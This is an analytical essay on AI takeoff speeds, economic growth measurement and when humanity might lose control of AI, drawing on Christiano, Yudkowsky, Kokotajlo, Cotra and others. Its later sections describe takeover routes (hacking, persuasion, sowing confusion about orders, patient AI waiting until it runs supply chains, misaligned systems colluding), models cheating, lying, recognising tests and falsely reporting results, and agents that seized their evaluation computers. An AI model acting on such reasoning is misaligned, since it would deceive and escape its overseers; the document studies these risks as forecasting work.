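In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet on a break with this pattern. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and the investor Andrew Ho that US GDP per person would rise at least 15% above its previous peak within a year by the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) puts the implied probability at 20%, so MacAskill's side presumably thinks the true chance is higher and Moll's side thinks it is lower. Growth of 15% a year would take five years to double output,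 so this bet is much easier to win than one on a one-year doubling.

### A thousand times cheaper

The bet's terms specify a particular statistical series because the method of measurement could decide the result. Suppose an economy spends $99 on services and $1 on computing. Over ten years, computing becomes a thousand times cheaper and people buy a thousand times as much of it, so they still spend $1. Services don't change. How much the economy has grown depends on how growth is measured.

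| Method | Growth in total output over ten years |
|---|---|
| Value everything at the first year's prices | Elevenfold |
| Value everything at the last year's prices | 1% |
| Chain the years together | 8% |

At the old prices, the new computing is worth $1,000, far more than everything else. At the new prices, the computing people had at the start was worth a tenth of a cent, so they have gained only about a dollar's worth. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis avoids relying on a single year's prices by chaining. It compares each period with the one before at both periods' prices, averages the two results, and multiplies the resulting growth factors together. The year in a phrase like "chained 2017 dollars" only sets the units, and doesn't mean that 2017 prices determine the growth rate.

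Chaining weights each good by its current share of spending. Computing in the example roughly doubles every year, but at 1% of spending it adds only about 0.7% a year to GDP. The same would be true if that 1% went on military drones. After ten years a country could have a thousand times as many drones, enough to defeat any neighbour, with little visible effect on its GDP growth. Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar point about energy use, chip production and military strength, any of which could grow explosively while consumers' demand for human services held GDP back.

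When the price of something falls a thousandfold, people may also want much less than a thousand times as much of it. Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* gives an example from Luis Garicano. The real price of artificial light fell by a factor of about 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, but people have only so many rooms to light, so lighting became a tiny part of GDP. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) discusses the economist Charles Jones's example of software, which is about 2% of the economy. If software became free and unlimited tomorrow and nobody changed jobs, the production function above, with σ at 0.5, would give a one-off gain of about 2%.

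Mistakes by statisticians are a smaller problem than the weights. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth between 1995 and 2014, when growth averaged 2.5%. Chained GDP is designed to measure the value of goods at the prices buyers pay, not the number of machines, and it does that fairly well.

A boom in machines would clearly raise measured GDP if machines took a large share of spending. A category that doubles every year and accounts for 30% of spending adds more than 20% a year to GDP by itself. Measured output could therefore double in a year during an industrial explosion, but only if buyers kept spending most of the world's income on the goods that were multiplying.

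### Who buys the output

Imas illustrates the difficulty with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners. Each owner eats ten fish and ten coconuts a day and wants no more. When machines take over the fishing, the workers move to the coconut groves and everyone can be better off. When machines take over the coconuts too, the workers have no wages, so they buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200.

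In a less extreme case, Imas supposes that workers receive 60% of income and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners spend 20 cents. If AI cuts the workers' share to 5%, and lower prices raise other spending only slightly, GDP falls from 100 to 52 even though the economy could produce far more. This version assumes that the owners' savings disappear. If the savings are invested instead, GDP needn't fall, but investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than 50%. He considers that unrealistic unless there are many more profitable investments.

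An industrial explosion would supply them. Investing more than half of output is roughly what Binder's model of automated industry assumes, and a machine that can make another machine within a year or so is a very good investment. During such a boom, factories would mostly buy from other factories, and GDP counts those purchases of new equipment in full. AI companies already spend this way on a smaller scale. *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that five US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025, a little over 1% of US GDP, and that forecasts for 2026 are about double that.

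Investors still need to believe that somebody will eventually want what the factories make. Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about how people value future consumption, saving can't fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating. The exception is an economy where people's desire to consume more fades quickly enough as they get richer, as it does for Imas's owners. Real owners might want longer lives, private space stations or more than their rivals have, and Imas himself doubts that people would stop finding new things to want.

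Governments could also buy the output, whether or not it benefits consumers. The United States devoted about two-fifths of its output to the military at the height of the Second World War. Two rival states with self-copying factories might easily spend as large a share, because either would fall far behind if the other's industry doubled a few more times than its own. Large public projects, such as replacing the world's energy system, could also absorb a lot of output, though they are less urgent. A shortage of demand is therefore a poor reason to rule out a one-year doubling, though it makes it fairly likely that any such doubling would consist mostly of machines and weapons.

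Imas thinks GDP is unlikely to fall, partly because governments would step in first. He suggests a public fund that owns a share of the machines and pays the income to everyone, as Alaska's fund does with its oil money. People without wages could then buy what the machines produced. But whatever they consumed would not go into building new factories, and in Binder's model consumption nearly halves industry's growth rate.

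## Whether a four-year doubling would come first

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four years must end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise, a takeoff would count as slow whenever output hadn't shrunk over the previous three years, because output would then have at least doubled over the four years that included the one-year doubling.

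Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so even in the takeoff that Christiano calls slow, the world economy would grow far faster than it ever has.

### Why weaker AI might transform the economy first

Christiano expected that AI able to raise growth to 50% a year would exist some years before AI able to raise it to 100%, so the most powerful AI would arrive in a world already in upheaval. His argument relies on investors' incentives. If somebody could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier half as much money would have bought a slightly worse AI that could still transform the economy. Its owners would have had six months of enormous profits, so somebody would almost certainly have built it.

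He chose a factor of four because he thought it would be more abrupt than anything in history. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checked this against estimates of world output since prehistoric times. It looked for periods in which output doubled in n years without having doubled in 4n years or less beforehand, and found two. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when farming began, and probably hadn't doubled in any 24,000-year period before that. The Industrial Revolution doesn't qualify. Neither does the doubling in the 300 years after 1300, because output had already doubled in the 1,200 years up to 1200.

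The evidence for the two exceptions is poor. Output figures for that era are mostly based on population estimates and an assumption that output per person hardly changed. Christiano accepted that he had been wrong about the lack of precedents, though he expected better data to make the jumps look smaller. If the estimates are roughly right, growth can depart sharply from its past trend when people find a new way of producing things, as they would in an AI economy.

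### How fast AI's output would have to grow

AI could improve gradually and still affect GDP suddenly. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI's share of the economy might stay too small to notice until AI was almost transformative. Christiano replied with some simple arithmetic. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is people's output plus AI's. People's output stays at 1. AI's output is a at the start of a year and grows k-fold each year. Total output doubles during the year if

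1 + ka = 2(1 + a)

which means that a = 1/(k − 2). If k is 2 or less, output never doubles within a year.

| Yearly growth in AI's output (k) | AI's output when the first one-year doubling starts | Total output then, compared with four years earlier | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2 | 2.9 times | Slow |
| 3-fold | 1 | 1.98 times | Slow, with a little ordinary growth |
| 4-fold | 0.5 | 1.5 times | Fast |
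| 8-fold | 0.17 | 1.17 times | Fast |

At threefold growth, total output falls just short of doubling over the four years, and even a small rise in people's output is enough to make it double. If people's output grows by 3% a year, the line between slow and fast is at a k of about 3.2.

Growth speeds up abruptly even on the slow side of that line. With k at 3 and people's output constant, total output grows by 2.4%, 7%, 20% and 50% in the four years, then doubles in the fifth.

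Christiano had earlier put the chance of a fast takeoff at 30%. In the same reply he raised it to 40–50%, because he thought AI's output was already growing more than threefold a year. But he put almost all of that probability on worlds close to the line between slow and fast takeoff. He gave less than a 10% chance to AI jumping from modest effects to overwhelming ones.

He also listed reasons why takeoff might be slower than the arithmetic suggests. The most important is that people and AI may produce more together than they would separately. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 2 instead of infinite, total output is (1 + √a)², where a is what AI could produce alone. With k at 4, the first one-year doubling still starts when a is 0.5, but output has already grown 2.7-fold over the previous four years, so takeoff is slow. Takeoff would be fast only if k were above about 5.6.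 One commenter thought people and AI would complement each other too little for the effect to matter, but agreed that slow takeoff would be likely if that was wrong.

Investment may also grow more slowly once it is enormous, and building data centres takes longer than copying software. On the other hand, AI might work mostly on AI research. If half of AI labour went into improving AI, progress could speed up when AI was doing the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions.

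Todd put revenue growth at the leading AI companies at eightfold a year in 2026, which looks fast by this standard. But the growth rate that matters is the one when AI's output rivals everyone else's, and AI companies are still a tiny part of the world economy. Sales of AI chips had been roughly doubling each year, so eightfold growth could continue until then only if chip production grew much faster or each chip earned far more. Christiano thought the biggest question was how large AI revenue would be just before transformative AI. If it reached tens of trillions of dollars a year, a slow takeoff would be very likely.

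### Output that stays on trend until the end

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the test in an online chat in September 2021. Yudkowsky mainly expected the economy to grow by about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. If AI then transformed the solar system within days, he was happy to count that as the first one-year doubling, with no four-year doubling before it.

He thought regulation would keep AI from having much effect on output before then. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and the remaining time is spent getting permission to sell it, so designing one faster would save almost no time. Rich countries could greatly increase output by allowing more housing and immigration, but they choose not to. The company whose AI ended the world might also know how to build a true self-driving car, but regulators would still have been a few years from approving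 it. He thought only an AI powerful enough to ignore or overcome governments would break the trend.

Yudkowsky also denied that a slightly weaker AI must have only a slightly weaker effect. Humans have reached the Moon, while chimpanzees, whose brains are much like ours, have made no progress towards it. No currency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas came out a year earlier and attracted a tenth of its transactions. He argued that an AI able to hide only 95% of its intentions would expect to get caught and so do nothing suspicious, whereas one that could hide all of them might attack.

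A slow takeoff also requires AI that is general enough to transform most industries but that nobody can turn into a self-improving system for at least four years. Yudkowsky asked what such an AI would be like and why nobody would manage that step sooner.

Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution did not optimize chimpanzees for usefulness, while engineers try to make every AI as useful as they can. If a small change makes AI much more general, they will look for it early, when the rest of the system is still weak. He also expected AI to overtake human researchers at about the point when it could improve AI as quickly as they did. Its impact might then double in about a year, but he saw no reason for it to double in seconds. He argued that if one system could go through runaway self-improvement in a day, an earlier one could have done so in a month, so the process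 would have started with the earlier system.

Yudkowsky's best physical analogy is a nuclear reactor. If each fission sets off an average of 0.999 others, the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 it keeps growing. After 10,000 generations, 1,000 neutrons would dwindle to none in the first case and grow to 22 million in the second, so a small improvement can completely change the eventual outcome. But neutrons go through 10,000 generations very quickly. If each generation took three months, about the time it takes to train a leading AI model, the same growth would take 2,500 years. A sudden explosion in AI needs a multiplication factor well above 1 or a much shorter generation.

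They also disagreed about how likely a surprise was. Yudkowsky expected the decisive system to be an odd prototype at the edge of the field, as the first nuclear reactor was at the edge of military research, so total investment in AI would be little help in predicting it. Christiano thought big leaps were much harder in a field where companies had spent trillions. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had leapt ahead at the board game Go because a large laboratory took over a problem that individual programmers had been working on. Christiano said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if companies had spent only $100 billion on research in the field's whole history and then spent $1 trillion in a single year.

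Regulation seems a weak reason to expect no growth anywhere. Christiano lists factories, solar panels, robots, chips and mining equipment among the things AI could expand, and some governments would surely allow that. These industries would also grow most in Binder's model of an automated economy. For Yudkowsky to be right about output, AI probably has to become dangerous before it can run these industries. That is quite possible, given how far robots lag behind software.

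Both men can claim some support from the five years since. Coding assistants improved step by step and became very useful without any disaster, as Christiano predicted. World growth has stayed on trend, as Yudkowsky predicted, though by Christiano's arithmetic, too, AI would have had almost no effect on growth this early. They nearly agreed on one sign to watch for. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said such growth would fit Christiano's view much better than his own, provided AI clearly caused it and the economy wasn't just recovering from a bad year.

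### Whether there is still time

A slow takeoff takes years, so anyone who expects one should be surprised if extremely powerful AI arrives while growth is still normal. Christiano and Cotra mostly took normal growth as a reason to expect powerful AI later, whereas Kokotajlo already expected it soon and so concluded that takeoff would be fast. He still argues that if superintelligence is only a few years away, weaker systems won't have time to double the economy first. AI progress since the original disagreement has fit Kokotajlo's dates better, and Cotra now expects AI to beat the best experts at every remote job in the early 2030s.

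The world economy shows no sign yet of doubling in four years. It grew by an estimated 3.4% in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IMF lowers global growth forecast for 2026 to 3.1 pct* (2026). The International Monetary Fund's July forecasts, as reported by the Australian Industry Group (2026), are 3.0% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. According to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026), demand created by AI is helping countries that supply the technology, while war is hurting energy importers. So the effect of AI that the IMF describes comes largely from people buying equipment for it, which is weak evidence of what AI itself can produce.

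The table shows how quickly the economy would have to speed up for a four-year doubling to finish in time if those forecasts are right.

| First one-year doubling starts in January | Last four years before it | Growth needed after 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2024–27 | Already too late |
| 2029 | 2025–28 | 82% in 2028 |
| 2030 | 2026–29 | 37% a year for two years |
| 2031 | 2027–30 | 25% a year for three years |
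| 2032 | 2028–31 | 19% a year for four years |

A one-year doubling that began before 2030 would therefore almost certainly mean a fast takeoff. But superintelligence in 2028 wouldn't necessarily bring such a doubling by 2030, because somebody would still have to build the factories. In one of Binder's models of converting today's economy, energy production takes 4.3 years to double and 2.3 years to double again. If total output followed the same path, takeoff would be slow, however quickly AI had become superintelligent.

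By the same arithmetic, an autonomous sector that doubles once a year has a k of 2, which is well on the slow side of the line. Binder's more speculative factories, designed for machines and doubling every four to eight months, would have a k between 2.8 and 8, which is mostly on the fast side. Self-copying micro-machines would be faster still. Kokotajlo's argument from short timelines therefore works only if superintelligence finds a way to produce things much faster than by building more of today's factories, and finds it before ordinary expansion has doubled output. That could happen, but a slow economic takeoff after a very fast intelligence explosion seems somewhat more likely.

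Users of the forecasting website Metaculus also lean slightly towards slow. Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) stood at 57% in April 2025, with a range from 40% to 65%, and was still at 57% in October. Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022) stood at 61% for the equivalent test with both periods doubled. But forecasters gave only a 43% chance of any four-year doubling before 2050 in WilliamKiely's *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2020). The 57% can't be the chance of a slow takeoff by 2050, since that would require a four-year doubling by then. Perhaps forecasters were assuming that growth would explode and predicting only whether it would do so slowly or quickly. The questions also drew different groups, with 222 people answering the one about order and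 92 the one about 2050.

Another Metaculus forecast supports a delay between AGI and rapid growth. *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* had a median of about four years from AGI to the first year in which world output is 25% above its previous peak, with a range from two years before AGI to fifteen years after it.

### Kokotajlo's case against the test

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that the important event is the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. He thinks the order of the doublings is the wrong question. Advances in AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two might require different abilities and follow after different delays. Anyone who uses one to date the other has to explain why they should happen at about the same time.

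He gives several ways the point of no return could come first. Speeding up the whole economy probably requires AI that is cheaper than the workers it replaces, but a single AI that cost a million dollars a day could be worth using to steer a political faction. New products need factories and customers, and established firms resist them. A war can be over sooner, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. A hostile AI might not need a war. If the method meant to make it safe had failed, it would only have to help persuade the authorities that the method had worked, as many respected people would already be saying. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI off the market, so that it affected their power long before it affected GDP.

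Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, and it was fairly clear that they would shape the world. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated to about 1760, and world growth only picked up around 1850. He warns against relying on this example much. Its obvious weakness is that conquest took the Europeans centuries, so it shows that power can shift without a rise in world growth, but not that this can happen within a few years.

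Christiano wasn't persuaded and still expected growth to speed up before the point of no return. He argued that AI products take far less time to develop than earlier technologies did, so companies could use them to speed up growth in the months or years before much better versions existed. This is a good answer for software, but robots and factories take longer, and a large rise in world output needs a lot of both.

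Kokotajlo would judge the speed of takeoff by conditions before the point of no return rather than by economic output. He asks whether smaller failures have warned people, whether the leading AI systems differ from one another, whether many people are worried, whether several projects are close to the front, and whether the world has already become strange. The more of these conditions hold, the slower he would judge the takeoff to be.

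His definition and Christiano's can give opposite answers. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, people see years of warnings and profitable AI products, but the products spread so slowly that growth later jumps from 3% to 300% a year without a period of 30% growth in between. Takeoff is slow by his definition and fast by Christiano's. In another, a government takes over all the large computing centres in its country and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is too expensive to transform the economy but clever enough to neutralise the people who might have stopped it. World output later doubles in four years before it doubles in one, so takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition, although people lost their chance to change the outcome before growth sped up.

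## Where loss of control falls in the sequence

Forecasts of lost control often conflate three events that could happen years apart. AI might become impossible for people to correct, it might gain governing power, or it might stop needing people. Only the third requires self-replicating industry.

### Three events under one name

An AI is beyond correction once nobody can stop, retrain or replace it. It can reach that point without political power, as a computer worm does when it copies itself faster than anyone can delete it. Dependence could have the same effect without any hostility. A company whose AI did all its research might never dare to switch it off, even if it could.

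AI holds governing power when it decides what happens in the world, as people do now. Christiano calls this a takeover. He says a president who wanted to stop the AI systems would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. As one of the four milestones, loss of control combines these two events.

AI that can do without people is self-sufficient AI, which Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, considers plausible within five to ten years.

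The first two events don't require automated industry, because AI could rely on human workers whom it paid, persuaded or governed. Human rulers have depended on their subjects for food and soldiers, and many have kept power against their subjects' wishes. Cotra expects AI to automate physical work even if it has already taken over, so the factories could result from loss of control rather than be required for it.

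Workers would still have some leverage. If everyone at the power stations walked out, the AI would stop running. But they would have to agree that something was wrong and act together, and their own hospitals would lose power too. In the conversation with Lee, Cotra suggests tracking whether the remaining workers need specialised expertise or can simply follow the AI's instructions. Workers with that expertise would have much more leverage. An AI that needs ten thousand experienced chip engineers has to keep those particular people willing, but one that can talk anyone through the job can replace a striker with the next applicant.

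Kokotajlo distinguished loss of control from human extinction in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Patel introduced him as someone who thinks AI is likely to kill us all within a few years. Kokotajlo replied that he doesn't think we will probably all be dead in a couple of years. He thinks that unless the AI companies slow down substantially, people will probably have lost control by then to misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers didn't intend. Pointing out that AI still needs electricians doesn't rebut this prediction.

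### A government overthrown within a year

Christiano now runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. From 9 to 11 November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto, speaking for himself, not OpenAI. He began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years. He said any number would be a subjective opinion, because there is no model or set of past cases to base it on. He would put the chance of a takeover at about a coin flip if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real chance is much lower, because he doesn't expect them to go that fast.

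In an interview the following week, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. He thought people would have very little chance of controlling such systems or competing with them. He put the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers proceed at full speed without precautions.

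The one-in-three figure is about what AI could do. A superintelligence might not try to take over, or its developers might contain it. If a superintelligence had a one-in-three chance of taking over within the year, for example, the overall risk of a takeover would be one in nine, or about 11%.

He revised these numbers recently. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). Over the next two months he also raised the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating from 50% to about two-thirds, though he warned that the data were weak. He was reacting to AI's results in mathematics and computer science and to METR's report on Anthropic. He also cited a Center for AI Safety test made up of freelance jobs that take about ten hours each.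 AI now does around 40% of them acceptably, up from fewer than 2% a year earlier.

All this is evidence about how soon AI will be able to take over, while his evidence about whether it would try comes from how companies train it. Training rewards high scores, and models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

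Christiano's main example is a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the platform and ended up in control of the computers running their evaluation. He thinks this followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't come to see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

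Those are large omissions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who largely shares Christiano's worries, lists several ways a more powerful version of the incident could end well. The AI might get its high score and have no further use for the computers, it might decide the risks weren't worth it, or people might notice while they could still undo the damage. Christiano would presumably reply that a very capable AI with a hard enough goal has reasons to keep going, if only to stop people from reversing what it has done. One of the main disagreements between sceptics and worriers is whether small incidents like this would grow or die out, and one incident can't settle it.

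### What AI would have on its side

Christiano lists hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons as areas where AI could have an advantage. He also expects AI systems to be numerous and fast. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that, if progress continues as it has since 2018, in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster.

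Hacking and persuasion need only data centres and an internet connection, so AI could have those advantages before industry changes at all. But drones and robots have to be built first.

The political advantages may matter most for the timing. In Gibbs (2026), *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano describes AI recruiting human allies and playing people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut the AI down, ordinary people might not know whether the AI was out of control or whether a government or technology company was abusing it. If enough people were also unsure whose side the army was on, the AI wouldn't have to defeat the army.

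Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, thinks all this greatly underestimates armed forces. As a company commander in the US military, he was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and weapons. He says AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. The United States has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad, and most of its military equipment is offline and needs people to operate it. The military also changes slowly. Some cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

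Steckler's figures are a good reason to doubt that AI could beat the US military by force in 2027, but they count for less against a political takeover. He discusses AI persuading or threatening leaders into ordering troops to stand down, and regards it as one more unlikely step that has to go right. Yet soldiers have often stayed in their barracks during a coup because they didn't know who was in charge, and an army's helicopters wouldn't protect against a takeover if its commanders couldn't tell which orders were genuine.

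Rivalry between people could also lead to a loss of control. Christiano told Patel that AI companies' security is too weak to keep a very powerful model from leaking or being stolen. Suppose a company pauses because its new model looks dangerous, and a foreign government then steals the model. Each side could still switch off its own copy, but neither would want to while the other kept going, so people would have lost the ability to stop before any AI had resisted them. Gibbs reports that Christiano considers something like this one of the most likely routes to an extremely bad outcome, and that he wants companies to stop training bigger, smarter models until they can slow down safely later.

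### What remains of slow takeoff

Christiano's warning that people could lose control within a year sounds like a reversal, because he used to be the best-known advocate of slow takeoff. In Patel's earlier interview, also titled *Paul Christiano* (2023), Christiano put the chance of extremely powerful AI at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. He thought then that in a typical future, groups of people would keep competing economically and militarily, with AI doing more and more of the work.

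Christiano still holds much of his earlier view. He expects each AI system to be only somewhat better than the one before, and he treats small incidents as previews of larger ones. Zvi Mowshowitz remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described nearly the same world in 2016. Christiano says the most obvious mistake in his old predictions was expecting AI to progress far more slowly than it has.

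But the argument depends heavily on timing. He had reasoned that slightly weaker AI would transform the economy before the strongest AI arrived, because owners of the weaker AI would have had months of enormous profits from it. He can now imagine AI going from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. The slightly weaker systems would still exist, but each would be the best available for only a few weeks, which is too short for any company to build a factory or even sign many contracts.

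He once thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, but he can no longer be as confident of that either. The International Monetary Fund expects growth of 3.4% in 2027, so a takeover by November 2027 would almost certainly come before any year of 10% growth. If "very likely" meant 90%, that left a 10% chance of catastrophe coming first. A 10% risk of takeover in the first year alone accounts for all of that, and he thinks much of the danger comes later.

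Takeoff could still be slow by his definition, because even a superintelligence would have to build factories. But people might have lost control before the four-year doubling began.

### From automated research to misaligned AI in charge

Kokotajlo reaches a similar conclusion through the automation of AI research, which he expects soon. He thinks progress will more likely than not accelerate a lot once AI does all the research. AI's current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person to learn something, would then disappear fairly quickly. The resulting AI would learn flexibly from experience and outperform top experts. Unless companies have slowed down substantially by then, he expects the AI in charge to be misaligned.

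As AI development accelerates, Christiano expects large parts of it to become extremely hard for people to follow, so that they have to rely on AI to review other AI. Tests have become less useful because models can recognise them and adjust their behaviour. Christiano told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting us control superintelligence, and that the hope is for AI to find a solution during the intelligence explosion.

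Cotra described the resulting dilemma to 80,000 Hours. The safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all rely more on AI as it improves. Checking everything the AI does slows the company down, but if people stop checking, they give the AI the power to take over.

Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, disputes an earlier part of Kokotajlo's argument. He thinks a software-only intelligence explosion in the next few years is possible but unlikely. If he is right, companies could still automate research but would have more time to notice mistakes. The two also disagree about how AI that vastly outnumbers and outthinks us would treat us, and about how reassuring it is that today's models mostly seem nice.

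Their debate also considered the idea that misalignment would itself slow self-improvement. If automated researchers falsely reported success in one experiment out of five, a training method that combined ten of their results would have an 89% chance of including at least one false result. The company would have to check results before building on them, which would slow progress towards the speed of the people checking. This fits Erdil's general view better than Kokotajlo's.

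How much protection that gives depends on the kind of misalignment. An AI that cheats on its experiments produces worse models, so the company has a commercial reason to fix it. An AI that does excellent research while hiding its goals wouldn't slow progress. Developers who punish visible cheating may even turn some AIs of the first kind into the second. So misalignment might delay the early stages of an intelligence explosion, when the cheating is clumsy, but delay the later, more dangerous stages much less.

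### Losing control without an explosion

In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (Noahpinion, November 2026), the economist Noah Smith argues that this whole debate may have the wrong focus. He thinks that if an intelligence explosion is possible, it will happen and people can do little about it. Halving the pace of AI progress might delay it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe governments could arrange one. Once the explosion began, AI safety research would immediately fall behind, or AI would do that research itself and decide its own goals.

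He also doubts that steady progress would be any safer. AI has improved extremely fast at mathematics since 2023, and nobody counts that as an intelligence explosion. At the present rate, he says, AI will be superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years anyway.

His second point is much better than his first. Two extra years would be a long time for a company that needs to secure its models against theft, or for governments that need a way to check on one another. If experiments depend on computing power, a limit on chips would also slow the explosion itself. But Smith is right that people could lose control without any explosion. Someone who agrees with Erdil about the software loop still has to explain how people would stay in charge of AI that was better than them at nearly everything, even if that AI took fifteen years to develop.

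Smith adds that a new technology usually has little effect on an industry until it is good enough to be worth adopting, and then transforms that industry quickly. If AI works the same way, each institution might hand over its decisions to AI rather suddenly, even if AI's abilities improved smoothly.

Cotra's thresholds show how power could pass this way. Once production reaches supremacy, keeping people in the factories lowers output, so owners have a reason to remove them. The same pressure applies to armies. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that we will increasingly need AI to protect us from AI, much as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Eventually every country would depend wholly on AI to defend it against other countries' AI-run militaries. Companies would probably train these systems in broadly similar ways, and if the American and Chinese systems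 were both severely misaligned, they might cooperate against both governments, even without sharing a goal.

An AI in that position might never need to fight for anything. Astral Codex Ten's *How Could AI Kill All Humans?* describes an AI that waits, behaving as well as today's models do while people give it their jobs, factories and armies. This happens faster than anyone expects because robots can build more robots. By the time the AI acts against people, it runs the whole supply chain and no longer needs them.

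Steckler's doubts apply more directly to this story than to a political coup. Militaries took decades to give up horses and may also take decades to give up soldiers. The public would see this happening, and Steckler expects people to become more alert to the dangers in the meantime. But a government that believed its rival was automating would have a strong reason to hurry, and Cotra's argument requires only that armies without AI lose to armies with it. Even with this warning, people might carry on because stopping alone seemed more dangerous.

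### Four possible orders

The table sets out when people might lose control, compared with the growth of automated industry.

| When people lose control | What this assumes | What warning people would get |
|---|---|---|
| Before visible growth | AI research speeds up sharply within a year or two. Hacking, persuasion and influence over a few institutions are enough to take power, and human workers keep the machines running. | Months, mostly from incidents in testing and from data inside AI companies. Growth figures and robot sales look normal. |
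| During the industrial build-out | AI needs some physical power of its own but can still use people for the rest. Companies and armies hand over control before their factories are self-sufficient. | A few years of unusually fast growth, rising robot production and AI in military command. |
| After the build-out | People stay in charge, or seem to, until machines can do everything. AI is patient, or people give up their power bit by bit. | Many years of visible change. The AI may behave well throughout, so the main sign is how much people depend on it. |
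| Never | AI has goals that people are happy with, or people limit what it can do and keep enforcing the limits. | None is needed, but the world could look the same as in the row above. |

The top row is the hardest to rule out by waiting. In *AI #194*, Zvi Mowshowitz sees a real risk that people will pass the point of no return in 2027, but he tells readers also to be ready for a 2029 in which things look mostly normal. Both could happen, since people might pass that point without noticing. He also thinks many people moved their dates too far after METR's report. A quiet 2027 would be some evidence against the shortest forecasts, but it wouldn't show that people were still in control.

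In the bottom row, people can keep control and still get explosive growth, so a one-year doubling of the economy wouldn't by itself mean that they had lost control. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) summarises Kokotajlo's proposal for a deliberate slowdown, under which economic growth would still roughly double every year and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. If the growth rate doubled each year from today's 3%, it would reach 96% in the fifth year, almost enough to double the economy in twelve months.

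Never losing control would also be hard because, as Astral Codex Ten points out, people would have to keep superhuman AI under control for as long as humanity lasts. With a 1% chance of failure each year, they would have a 37% chance of keeping control for a century. At 0.1% a year, the chance would be 90%. An AI that actually wanted people to stay in charge would avoid this problem, so Astral Codex Ten argues for a pause until developers know how to build one.

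An AI that wanted power would have reasons both to wait and to hurry. Waiting would give people time to build the robots it needs, and acting too early could get it shut down. But companies replace their models every few months, and a newer model might have different goals or help expose the older one. Unless the AI expected its successors to want the same things, it would have to act while it was still the best model available, probably before the factories were finished.

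If superintelligence arrives within the next year or two, any loss of control would most likely come before growth speeds up, because very little automated industry could exist by then. If it takes until the 2030s, the period when automated industry is being built seems more dangerous. Armies and companies would be giving AI the physical power it now lacks, and each one that did so would make it harder for its rivals to refuse.

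## What an estimate of one milestone implies for the others

A forecast for one milestone limits what the forecaster can consistently say about the others, though often less than people assume. Someone can expect superintelligence in 2028 without expecting the economy to double by 2030. But anyone who expects AI to wipe out humanity by 2030 and keep running afterwards must also expect that machines won't need people by then.

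### Checking a set of forecasts

An event can't be more likely by a given date than something it requires. In the conversation between Cotra and Lee, Cotra says AI would have to be self-sufficient to carry out human extinction. Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance within twenty years. If he accepts Cotra's requirement, he must also give less than a 10% chance to extinction by an AI that survives it over the same period. His estimate doesn't limit the chance of loss of control, which AI could bring about while it still depended on people to run the power stations.

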